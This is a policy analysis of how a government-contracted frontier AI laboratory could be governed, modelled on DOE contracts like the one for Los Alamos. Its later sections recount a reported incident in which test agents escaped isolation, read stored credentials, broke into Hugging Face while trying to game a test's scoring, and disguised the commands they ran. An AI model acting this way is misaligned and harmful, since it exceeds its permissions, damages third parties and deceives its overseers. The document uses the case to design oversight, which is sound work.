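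DOE has reasons for paying contractors' costs in these disputes. Some complaints are unfounded, and an operator that earns a small fee would be reluctant to dismiss a bad employee if it had to cover the cost of each dispute from that fee. But the arrangement also lets the contractor prolong a dispute at little expense to itself while the employee's costs grow, which may lead someone with a good case to accept a poor settlement.

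In 2019 a federal appeals court held that DOE did not have to reimburse Bechtel for defending and settling discrimination claims by two former Hanford employees. Under the court's approach, a contractor can recover the cost of a settlement only if the employee had very little chance of winning. A contracting officer could apply similar reasoning to whistleblower claims, although the case did not involve one.

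### A possible end to Part 708

Part 708 is a regulation, so DOE can change it without Congress. In May 2026 DOE published a rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), under which Part 708 would have expired on 13 July 2027 unless the Energy Secretary extended it. The rule carried out a presidential order on energy regulations, and DOE argued that it needed a deadline to make itself review old rules.

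DOE gave its rules on classified information and the reliability of nuclear workers five years because it said they protect people, facilities and secrets. It left out its main nuclear safety rules, partly because the indemnity for contractors depends on them. Employees who report faked tests also protect people and facilities, but DOE did not explain why the rule protecting them got only one year.

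The rule never took effect. DOE had expected no controversy, but critics objected that regulations could lapse automatically even if DOE never held the public consultation it had promised. DOE withdrew the rule on 9 July, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal was still pending. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected conduct* shows that Part 708 was still in force in August.

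If Part 708 lapsed, sections 211 and 4712 would remain, because only Congress can repeal them. Employees would lose the broader right to refuse dangerous work. DOE's power to fine contractors for retaliation related to nuclear safety would also be in doubt, since those fines are for violating Part 708's ban on retaliation.

### What employees of AI companies have now

Most American workers have no general federal protection for reporting something dangerous but legal, and much of what might be dangerous in AI development is legal. California partly addressed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could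 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the employee monthly updates. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if they win, recover legal fees. The burden of proof is much the same as for a DOE contractor's employee.

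SB 53's main weakness is that its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but an engineer on another team who noticed that the model weights were poorly guarded might not. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer only for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

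Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who predicted a government AGI project, has said that the company reprimanded him after he sent board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. It denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal, and Aschenbrenner has said the stated reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. Even if SB 53 had existed then, the two sides could have argued over whether it covered his job and his memo.

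A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or dangers to public safety to their employer, a regulator or Congress. They could file retaliation complaints with the Labor Department, sue if it took more than 180 days to decide, and win double back pay. Companies could not make them waive these rights or force them into private arbitration. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

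The ban on waivers addresses a problem that AI companies have already had. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. It abandoned the practice after journalists reported it.

Section 4712 may already protect some AI employees, because it covers federal contractors of all kinds and companies such as OpenAI sell to the government. Its wording on dangers to public health or safety does not clearly require a link to the federal contract. An employee who reported such a danger to Congress could try to rely on it, though a court might decide that the law applies only to federal work.

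### What a DOE contract would change

If an AI developer became a DOE laboratory, Part 708 would protect everyone the contractor employed there, including the engineer worried about the weights. They could report waste and mismanagement as well as catastrophic risks, go directly to Congress, and refuse work that they reasonably feared would seriously injure someone. Section 4712 would clearly apply too, and no exit agreement could waive its protections.

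They would lack some of the protections that nuclear workers have. Section 211 covers employees who report violations of the nuclear statutes at contractors that DOE indemnifies for nuclear accidents. It would not normally cover an AI researcher who reported a dangerous training run, so the researcher could not use the route to court that saved Tamosaitis's case. DOE's power to fine contractors for retaliation is also limited to nuclear safety. The staff might also lose SB 53's protections if the laboratory were outside California or on land where state law has limited force.

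Classification would make it riskier for AI researchers to report wrongdoing. A researcher who thinks a company is being reckless can now resign and describe the danger in public, subject to contracts and trade secret law. The worst likely result is a lawsuit or losing valuable shares. If the work were classified, the same researcher could go to prison for disclosing classified information, and would need the government's permission before publishing anything about the work. They could still speak to a cleared official, but that official might belong to the department that ordered the work.

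The researcher could also lose their security clearance. A nuclear engineer without one can look for a job at a commercial reactor. But if the government had banned frontier research at private companies, as one participant in the forecasting workshop suggested, an AI researcher without a clearance could not do that research anywhere in the country.

Protection would also depend on the laboratory's customers. Section 4712 excludes disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies and anything an employee learns while working for one under contract. A frontier AI laboratory would probably do a good deal of work for those agencies. Its staff would then have to rely on the separate whistleblower laws for intelligence work, under which complaints go to inspectors general and agency heads, with no right to a jury trial.

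## How the contract would have to change for a frontier AI developer

A government that wanted a contractor to run a frontier AI laboratory could start from the Los Alamos contract. The clauses on stopping work, approving senior managers and handing records to a successor would need little change. The terms on property, sales, pay and liability would need much more, because NNSA wrote them for a laboratory that works mainly for the government. No frontier AI developer works under such a contract, so its terms must mostly be inferred from the Los Alamos rules and what AI developers need.

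### Chips, data centres, weights and code

Under DOE's standard property clause, chips that the operator bought at the government's direct expense would belong to the government from the moment of sale. The government would not have to buy the data centres, because federal rules let an M&O contractor work in facilities that the government controls but does not own. Leasing data centres long-term would probably be quicker than building them. But the landlord should not be the operator or one of its parent companies, because the government could then lose the building when it changed operators.

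The computers would be expensive even by the standards of a weapons laboratory. jhallard, the former technical worker at a frontier AI company, wrote in 2026 that the leading companies had committed to buy computing power in deals worth billions or tens of billions of dollars. A $10 billion commitment is more than twice what NNSA committed to Triad in the 2025 fiscal year, though the computing commitment may cover several years. The companies were far from profitable and investors valued them at about 25 times their revenue, so they relied on investors to keep paying for growth.

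In a government-owned laboratory, Congress would have to provide the funding in place of those investors. The Los Alamos contract obliges NNSA to pay only if Congress appropriates the money. Chip suppliers would probably want a firmer promise, so Congress might need to provide several years' funding in advance.

The contract should name model weights as government property, including partly trained versions saved during training. This would be simple for a model trained from scratch with public money. But an existing AI company would arrive with weights and code it had already paid for. The government could buy them, license them or ask the operator to start again. A licence would be cheapest, but it would have to pass to any later operator. Otherwise, after ending the contract, the government could own the chips but have no right to run the model.

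Even with full government ownership, a new AI operator would receive less than Triad did when it took over Los Alamos in 2018. According to RAND's study of securing model weights (2024), someone who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and enough computing power to run it. Training the next model takes more knowledge, which a later RAND report describes as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Most of the Los Alamos staff stayed when the operator changed, but AI researchers have more employers to choose from.

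### Sales to the public

An FFRDC may not use its privileged access to government information and facilities to compete with private companies. An AI laboratory with that status would therefore struggle to sell a chatbot or coding assistant on ordinary commercial terms. DOE could give the laboratory an M&O contract without FFRDC status, as it does for the Pantex plant, but the government would then compete with companies it might also want to regulate.

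If sales ended, public money could replace the lost revenue but not the data from customers that help to improve the next model.

Customers may come to matter less. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect that once AI systems can do most AI research, a model will be worth more for the research it does inside the laboratory than for the revenue it earns from customers. If so, losing customers would hurt a developer least at the stage when a government would most want control. But this is a forecast, and the document it comes from argues for very strict security.

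Strict security would limit sales in any case. The same draft keeps the network that holds the most capable models off the internet, so a laboratory could not serve millions of customers from it. One workable compromise would be to keep the newest models inside and license older ones to private companies, which would sell access and report back on how people use them. The government would have to accept that the licensed models were easier to steal.

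### Who could run it

The Los Alamos contract requires that running the laboratory be the operator's only purpose. An existing AI company would therefore have to set up a new company to sign it, perhaps with a university or a non-profit such as Battelle as a partner.

The parent company would still have a conflict of interest if it kept its commercial business. It could learn about the government's plans, and its rivals would not want the new laboratory to test their models. Researchers who own shares in AI companies would have a personal conflict too. The contract could require separate staff and computers, make researchers sell their shares, and bar the parent from using the laboratory's methods until the government published them. Each of these terms would make the contract less attractive to the companies best able to do the work.

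jhallard sorts AI companies by whether they are at the frontier and whether they are willing to do what the government wants, and assumes for the sake of argument that none is both. That may be too pessimistic. But an open competition would tend to attract the willing companies, and some of them might be behind.

The government would also have few bidders. jhallard counts only three or four companies that can produce the best models. If one of them ran the laboratory badly, the government would have to choose among its rivals, and a rival might want to replace the laboratory's code with its own. At Los Alamos, by contrast, a new operator takes over the existing plutonium facility and procedures.

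### Pay

NNSA limits the pay it will reimburse, for example by capping retention pay at 2.5% of base salaries. Such limits suit a workforce in which people in similar jobs earn similar amounts. jhallard suggests that an AI researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Under the 2.5% cap, an AI laboratory with 1,000 staff and an average base salary of $400,000 would have $10 million a year for retention, less than the largest individual packages that Meta has offered.

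The government could lift the salary limits for a named group of researchers, as long as it was ready to defend their pay to Congress. Letting the parent company supplement salaries with its own shares would be politically easier but would bring back the conflict of interest.

Some researchers would work for lower pay. As jhallard points out, OpenAI attracted leading researchers as a non-profit that offered them little prospect of getting rich. But a secret laboratory could not offer the freedom to publish that FAS counts on to attract staff.

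### Harm outside the laboratory

The government's indemnity for nuclear accidents would not cover an AI accident. Under DOE's ordinary insurance clause, taxpayers would still pay for most harm to outsiders. But without a similar indemnity for AI, payment could depend on whether Congress had appropriated the money.

An AI operator might also have a weak defence in court. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If a DOE contractor's agents did the same, the contractor could argue that the government had approved the test. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Hencely*, that argument would probably fail, because the government would not have authorised the break-in.

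A fair contract would treat harm during development differently from harm after release. The operator controls its own experiments, so it could pay for the damage they cause up to a limit, perhaps a year's fee. If the government decided to release a model, charging the operator for a risk that officials had knowingly accepted would be harder to justify. Private companies that sold the older models could buy insurance against misuse by their customers.

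### What the operator could decide

The table infers how the rules that reserve policy decisions for federal employees would apply to AI.

| Decision | Operator's role | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Advise, then carry out | It commits a great deal of public money and could produce a dangerous system. The operator could decide on runs below a fixed size |
| Set safety thresholds | Advise | The choice determines how much risk the public must bear, which is a matter of policy |
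| Deploy a model publicly | Advise, then carry out | It affects people who have no say in the contract |
| Supply the military | Carry out | Military policy belongs to the government, though the operator should report if a model is unreliable for the task |
| Release the weights | Advise, then carry out | Nobody can take them back |
| Shut a system down | Decide in an emergency | Waiting for permission could be worse than stopping by mistake |

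In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training runs, but for a project under direct government control. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over the project's main decisions, especially whether to train new models or give existing ones wider permissions. If a contractor ran the project, the board would have to be federal, because otherwise a private body would be exercising the government's power.

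Official approval could easily become a formality. According to jhallard, researchers make important choices during training under extreme time pressure and often on instinct. No official could usefully approve each one. It would make more sense for the government to approve the boundaries of a run, such as its computing budget, the tools the model may use, its network connections and the events that would stop it. The operator could then work freely within them.

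RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so even these older models would have exceeded DOE's $50 million threshold for approving construction projects in stages. Cost alone would be a poor test, though, because better methods can make a dangerous model cheaper to train.

The emergency power to shut a system down should not include the power to restart it. After a serious incident, someone other than the team that ran the system should make that decision. The government would also decide whether to permanently withdraw a model that hospitals or businesses relied on, since a long interruption could itself do harm.

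### Safety without a criticality limit

The criticality specialists at PF-4 sometimes get a calculation wrong, but they agree on what they are calculating. AI researchers have no comparable number.

Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed the companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and found many of their thresholds vague. Anthropic had not defined the capabilities that would put a model in its fourth safety level, although it expected to build such a model within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would make it act. In August 2026, OpenAI was still developing its rules on which kinds of model misbehaviour its staff must escalate.

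An AI contract therefore could not hold the operator to a fixed technical standard, as DOE does with its contractors. It could require the operator to explain before each large run why it believed the run was safe, and pay a separate group to look for mistakes in the explanation. This would be weaker than a physical limit, because the operator and the reviewers could share a wrong assumption.

It would also go against a common view of how to manage a research laboratory. FAS cites an expert panel that concluded that the best government sponsors set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. In AI, the training method can itself create the danger. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which made them more likely to do it again.

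NNSA's yearly evaluation would be too slow for a frontier AI developer. jhallard says the leading companies overtake one another within weeks, and a model can fall behind its closed rivals within a quarter. NNSA decides a contractor's rating up to two and a half months after the year ends. By then, an AI laboratory might have replaced a model that caused problems during the year.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities, and whenever the project increased its "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms, by a set amount. At the time, OpenAI's framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's when it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's when it rose sixfold. A contract could adopt the strictest of these thresholds and keep the yearly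 rating for matters such as construction and accounting.

### Guarding something that can be copied

A laboratory can weigh its plutonium to check whether any is missing. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the laboratory has to stop the copy from leaving or detect it as it leaves.

The size of the largest models makes their weights harder to steal. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models took up terabytes of storage. Through a connection limited to one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to transfer. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits were very useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

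RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security. The top three are the most relevant to a frontier laboratory:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Software that lets people use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four independent layers |
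| 5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to top-secret rules, eight independent layers |

In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were only just finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. This was one person's impression, and companies do not publish enough for others to check it.

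RAND judged in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues now aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They plan for attackers with up to 1,000 experts, a budget of $1 billion and years to work. Their draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft. The Institute for Progress, a policy group, has proposed a national programme with the same goal.

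The weapons laboratories could supply some of what level 5 needs, but by no means all of it. The last column is partly inference.

| What the weights need | What the weapons laboratories have | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated network | Classified networks kept off the internet | Enough computing power on such a network to train a frontier model |
| Trusted staff | Government clearances | Faster investigations and a policy on foreign researchers |
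| Protected buildings | Guards, fences and restricted areas | Large data centres built to the same standard |
| Limits on outgoing data | Experience of controlling classified disks | Hardware that enforces the limits around the weights |
| Chips that protect weights while in use | Commercial chips from Nvidia and AMD | New chip designs, which take suppliers years |

Clearances may be the most valuable item on this list. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a determined foreign government. But the government could offer clearances to a private company through a classified contract without owning the company.

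Putting AI work at a weapons laboratory would also create new risks. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that the laboratories' unclassified systems are much more exposed than their weapons networks, and that partnerships give attackers more ways in. The United States could mistake an attempt to steal a commercial model for spying on nuclear systems, and might retaliate more strongly than it otherwise would. The threat of stronger retaliation could also deter some attackers, so the net effect is unclear.

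The laboratories have started to handle model weights themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built a prototype language model. They trained on each laboratory's data separately, exchanged weights after each round and combined the results, without sharing the data. This is useful practice, though a prototype is far from a frontier model. Exchanging weights between sites also fits poorly with the level 5 draft, which would keep each set of the most sensitive weights in one building and require staff to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether long-distance connections can be made safe enough, even with several layers of encryption.

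RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about models that have already been trained, concluding that level 5 data centres for running them can be built now with proven technology. Their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would suit national security work but not most customers. RAND recommends starting detailed designs and prototypes, so nobody has yet shown that such a centre would keep out a capable state. The conclusion does not extend to training, when researchers need to change the software constantly.

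### What would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI's own AI agents, not an outside thief, carried out the intrusion in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test.

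*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

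OpenAI's technical report, published the same day in August, shows how many chances the company had to stop sooner:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test in progress, but they decided not to stop it |
| 5 July | After a system failure, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service |
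| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack |

With a yearly evaluation, the government could only have punished OpenAI after the break-in. A federal inspector on site might have prevented it, but only with access to the alerts and the authority to stop the test. OpenAI's on-call staff had both on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and misjudged what they saw. An inspector could have made the same mistake.

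The inspector would also have had far too much to watch. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records to study, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, agents disguised in places which command they were running, and although they did so only on a small scale, this could have misled a person reading those records.

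OpenAI says the automated monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight. The June alert did not stop the test, so the more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

A different contract could first have helped in late May. If it had required OpenAI to report any unauthorised internet access to an outside authority and stop the affected work until that authority cleared it, someone outside the team would have been asking questions more than six weeks before the break-in. This might not have prevented the break-in, because the May activity came from different work and the agents found another way out within days of OpenAI's repairs in July. But the rule would have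 applied whether or not the one person on call recognised the danger.

A rule requiring work to stop is not enough by itself. At PF-4, workers were supposed to stop and stand back when they found a criticality violation, but in 2011 some carried on. An AI contract would need both an automatic stop and an outsider who could block a restart.

A review before the test, like the one that is supposed to precede each operation at PF-4, could also have helped. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and its creators had already warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Reviewers might have removed the impossible tasks, or at least asked what persistent agents would do when they could not solve them.

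A completely isolated network would probably have protected Hugging Face even if nobody had noticed anything wrong, but it would have done less to protect OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An outside overseer should therefore keep its own monitoring on computers that the laboratory's agents cannot reach. The level 5 draft does not yet include measures specifically for a misbehaving AI system, although many of its defences against spies would help.

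### Federal staff or a licensed company

The government could also employ the researchers directly, or leave the laboratory in private hands and require a licence and outside audits.

| Term | Contractor-run laboratory | Federal laboratory | Licensed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips and weights | Government | Government | Company |
| Commercial sales | If the contract allows them | If Congress allows them | Continue under the licence |
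| Pay | Above the civil-service level, within limits on reimbursement | Civil-service level, unless Congress makes an exception | Set by the company |
| Who pays for harm to outsiders | Mostly taxpayers | Taxpayers, where the law allows a claim | The company and its insurers |
| Who decides on public release | Government | Government | The company, unless the licence requires approval |
| Main penalty for failure | Loss of the contract | Discipline or dismissal of officials | A fine or loss of the licence |

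A federal laboratory would simplify the decision table, because properly appointed officials could make every decision in it and nobody would have to work out where a contractor's advice ended and government policy began. But the pay gap would be hardest to close there, and the department that ran the laboratory might still judge its safety.

A licensed company could keep its staff, customers and investors. Its licence could also require most of the measures that might have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, such as reporting unauthorised internet access and waiting for approval to restart. The licence would have to cover training and internal testing as well as public releases. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but was meant only for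 internal research. A licence that applied only to releases would not have covered that model.

The METR investigation shows why auditors would need legal powers. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment except free use of its models for the work. They praised the company's openness and stood by their findings. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, could remove non-public information from their report, and excluded its own response and planned fixes from their review. The investigators also admitted that some of their drafting choices reflected a worry that companies might not invite outsiders in again. Auditors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

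METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That could improve the next experiment but would be far too slow to stop one already in progress. For that, a licensing agency would need live alerts and the power to order a halt, much like a DOE field office.

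A licensed company might challenge a halt in court while its competitors moved ahead. Government ownership would avoid that dispute, but it would not make officials willing to order a halt. If they feared another country was catching up, they might be as reluctant to stop as a private company that would lose revenue.
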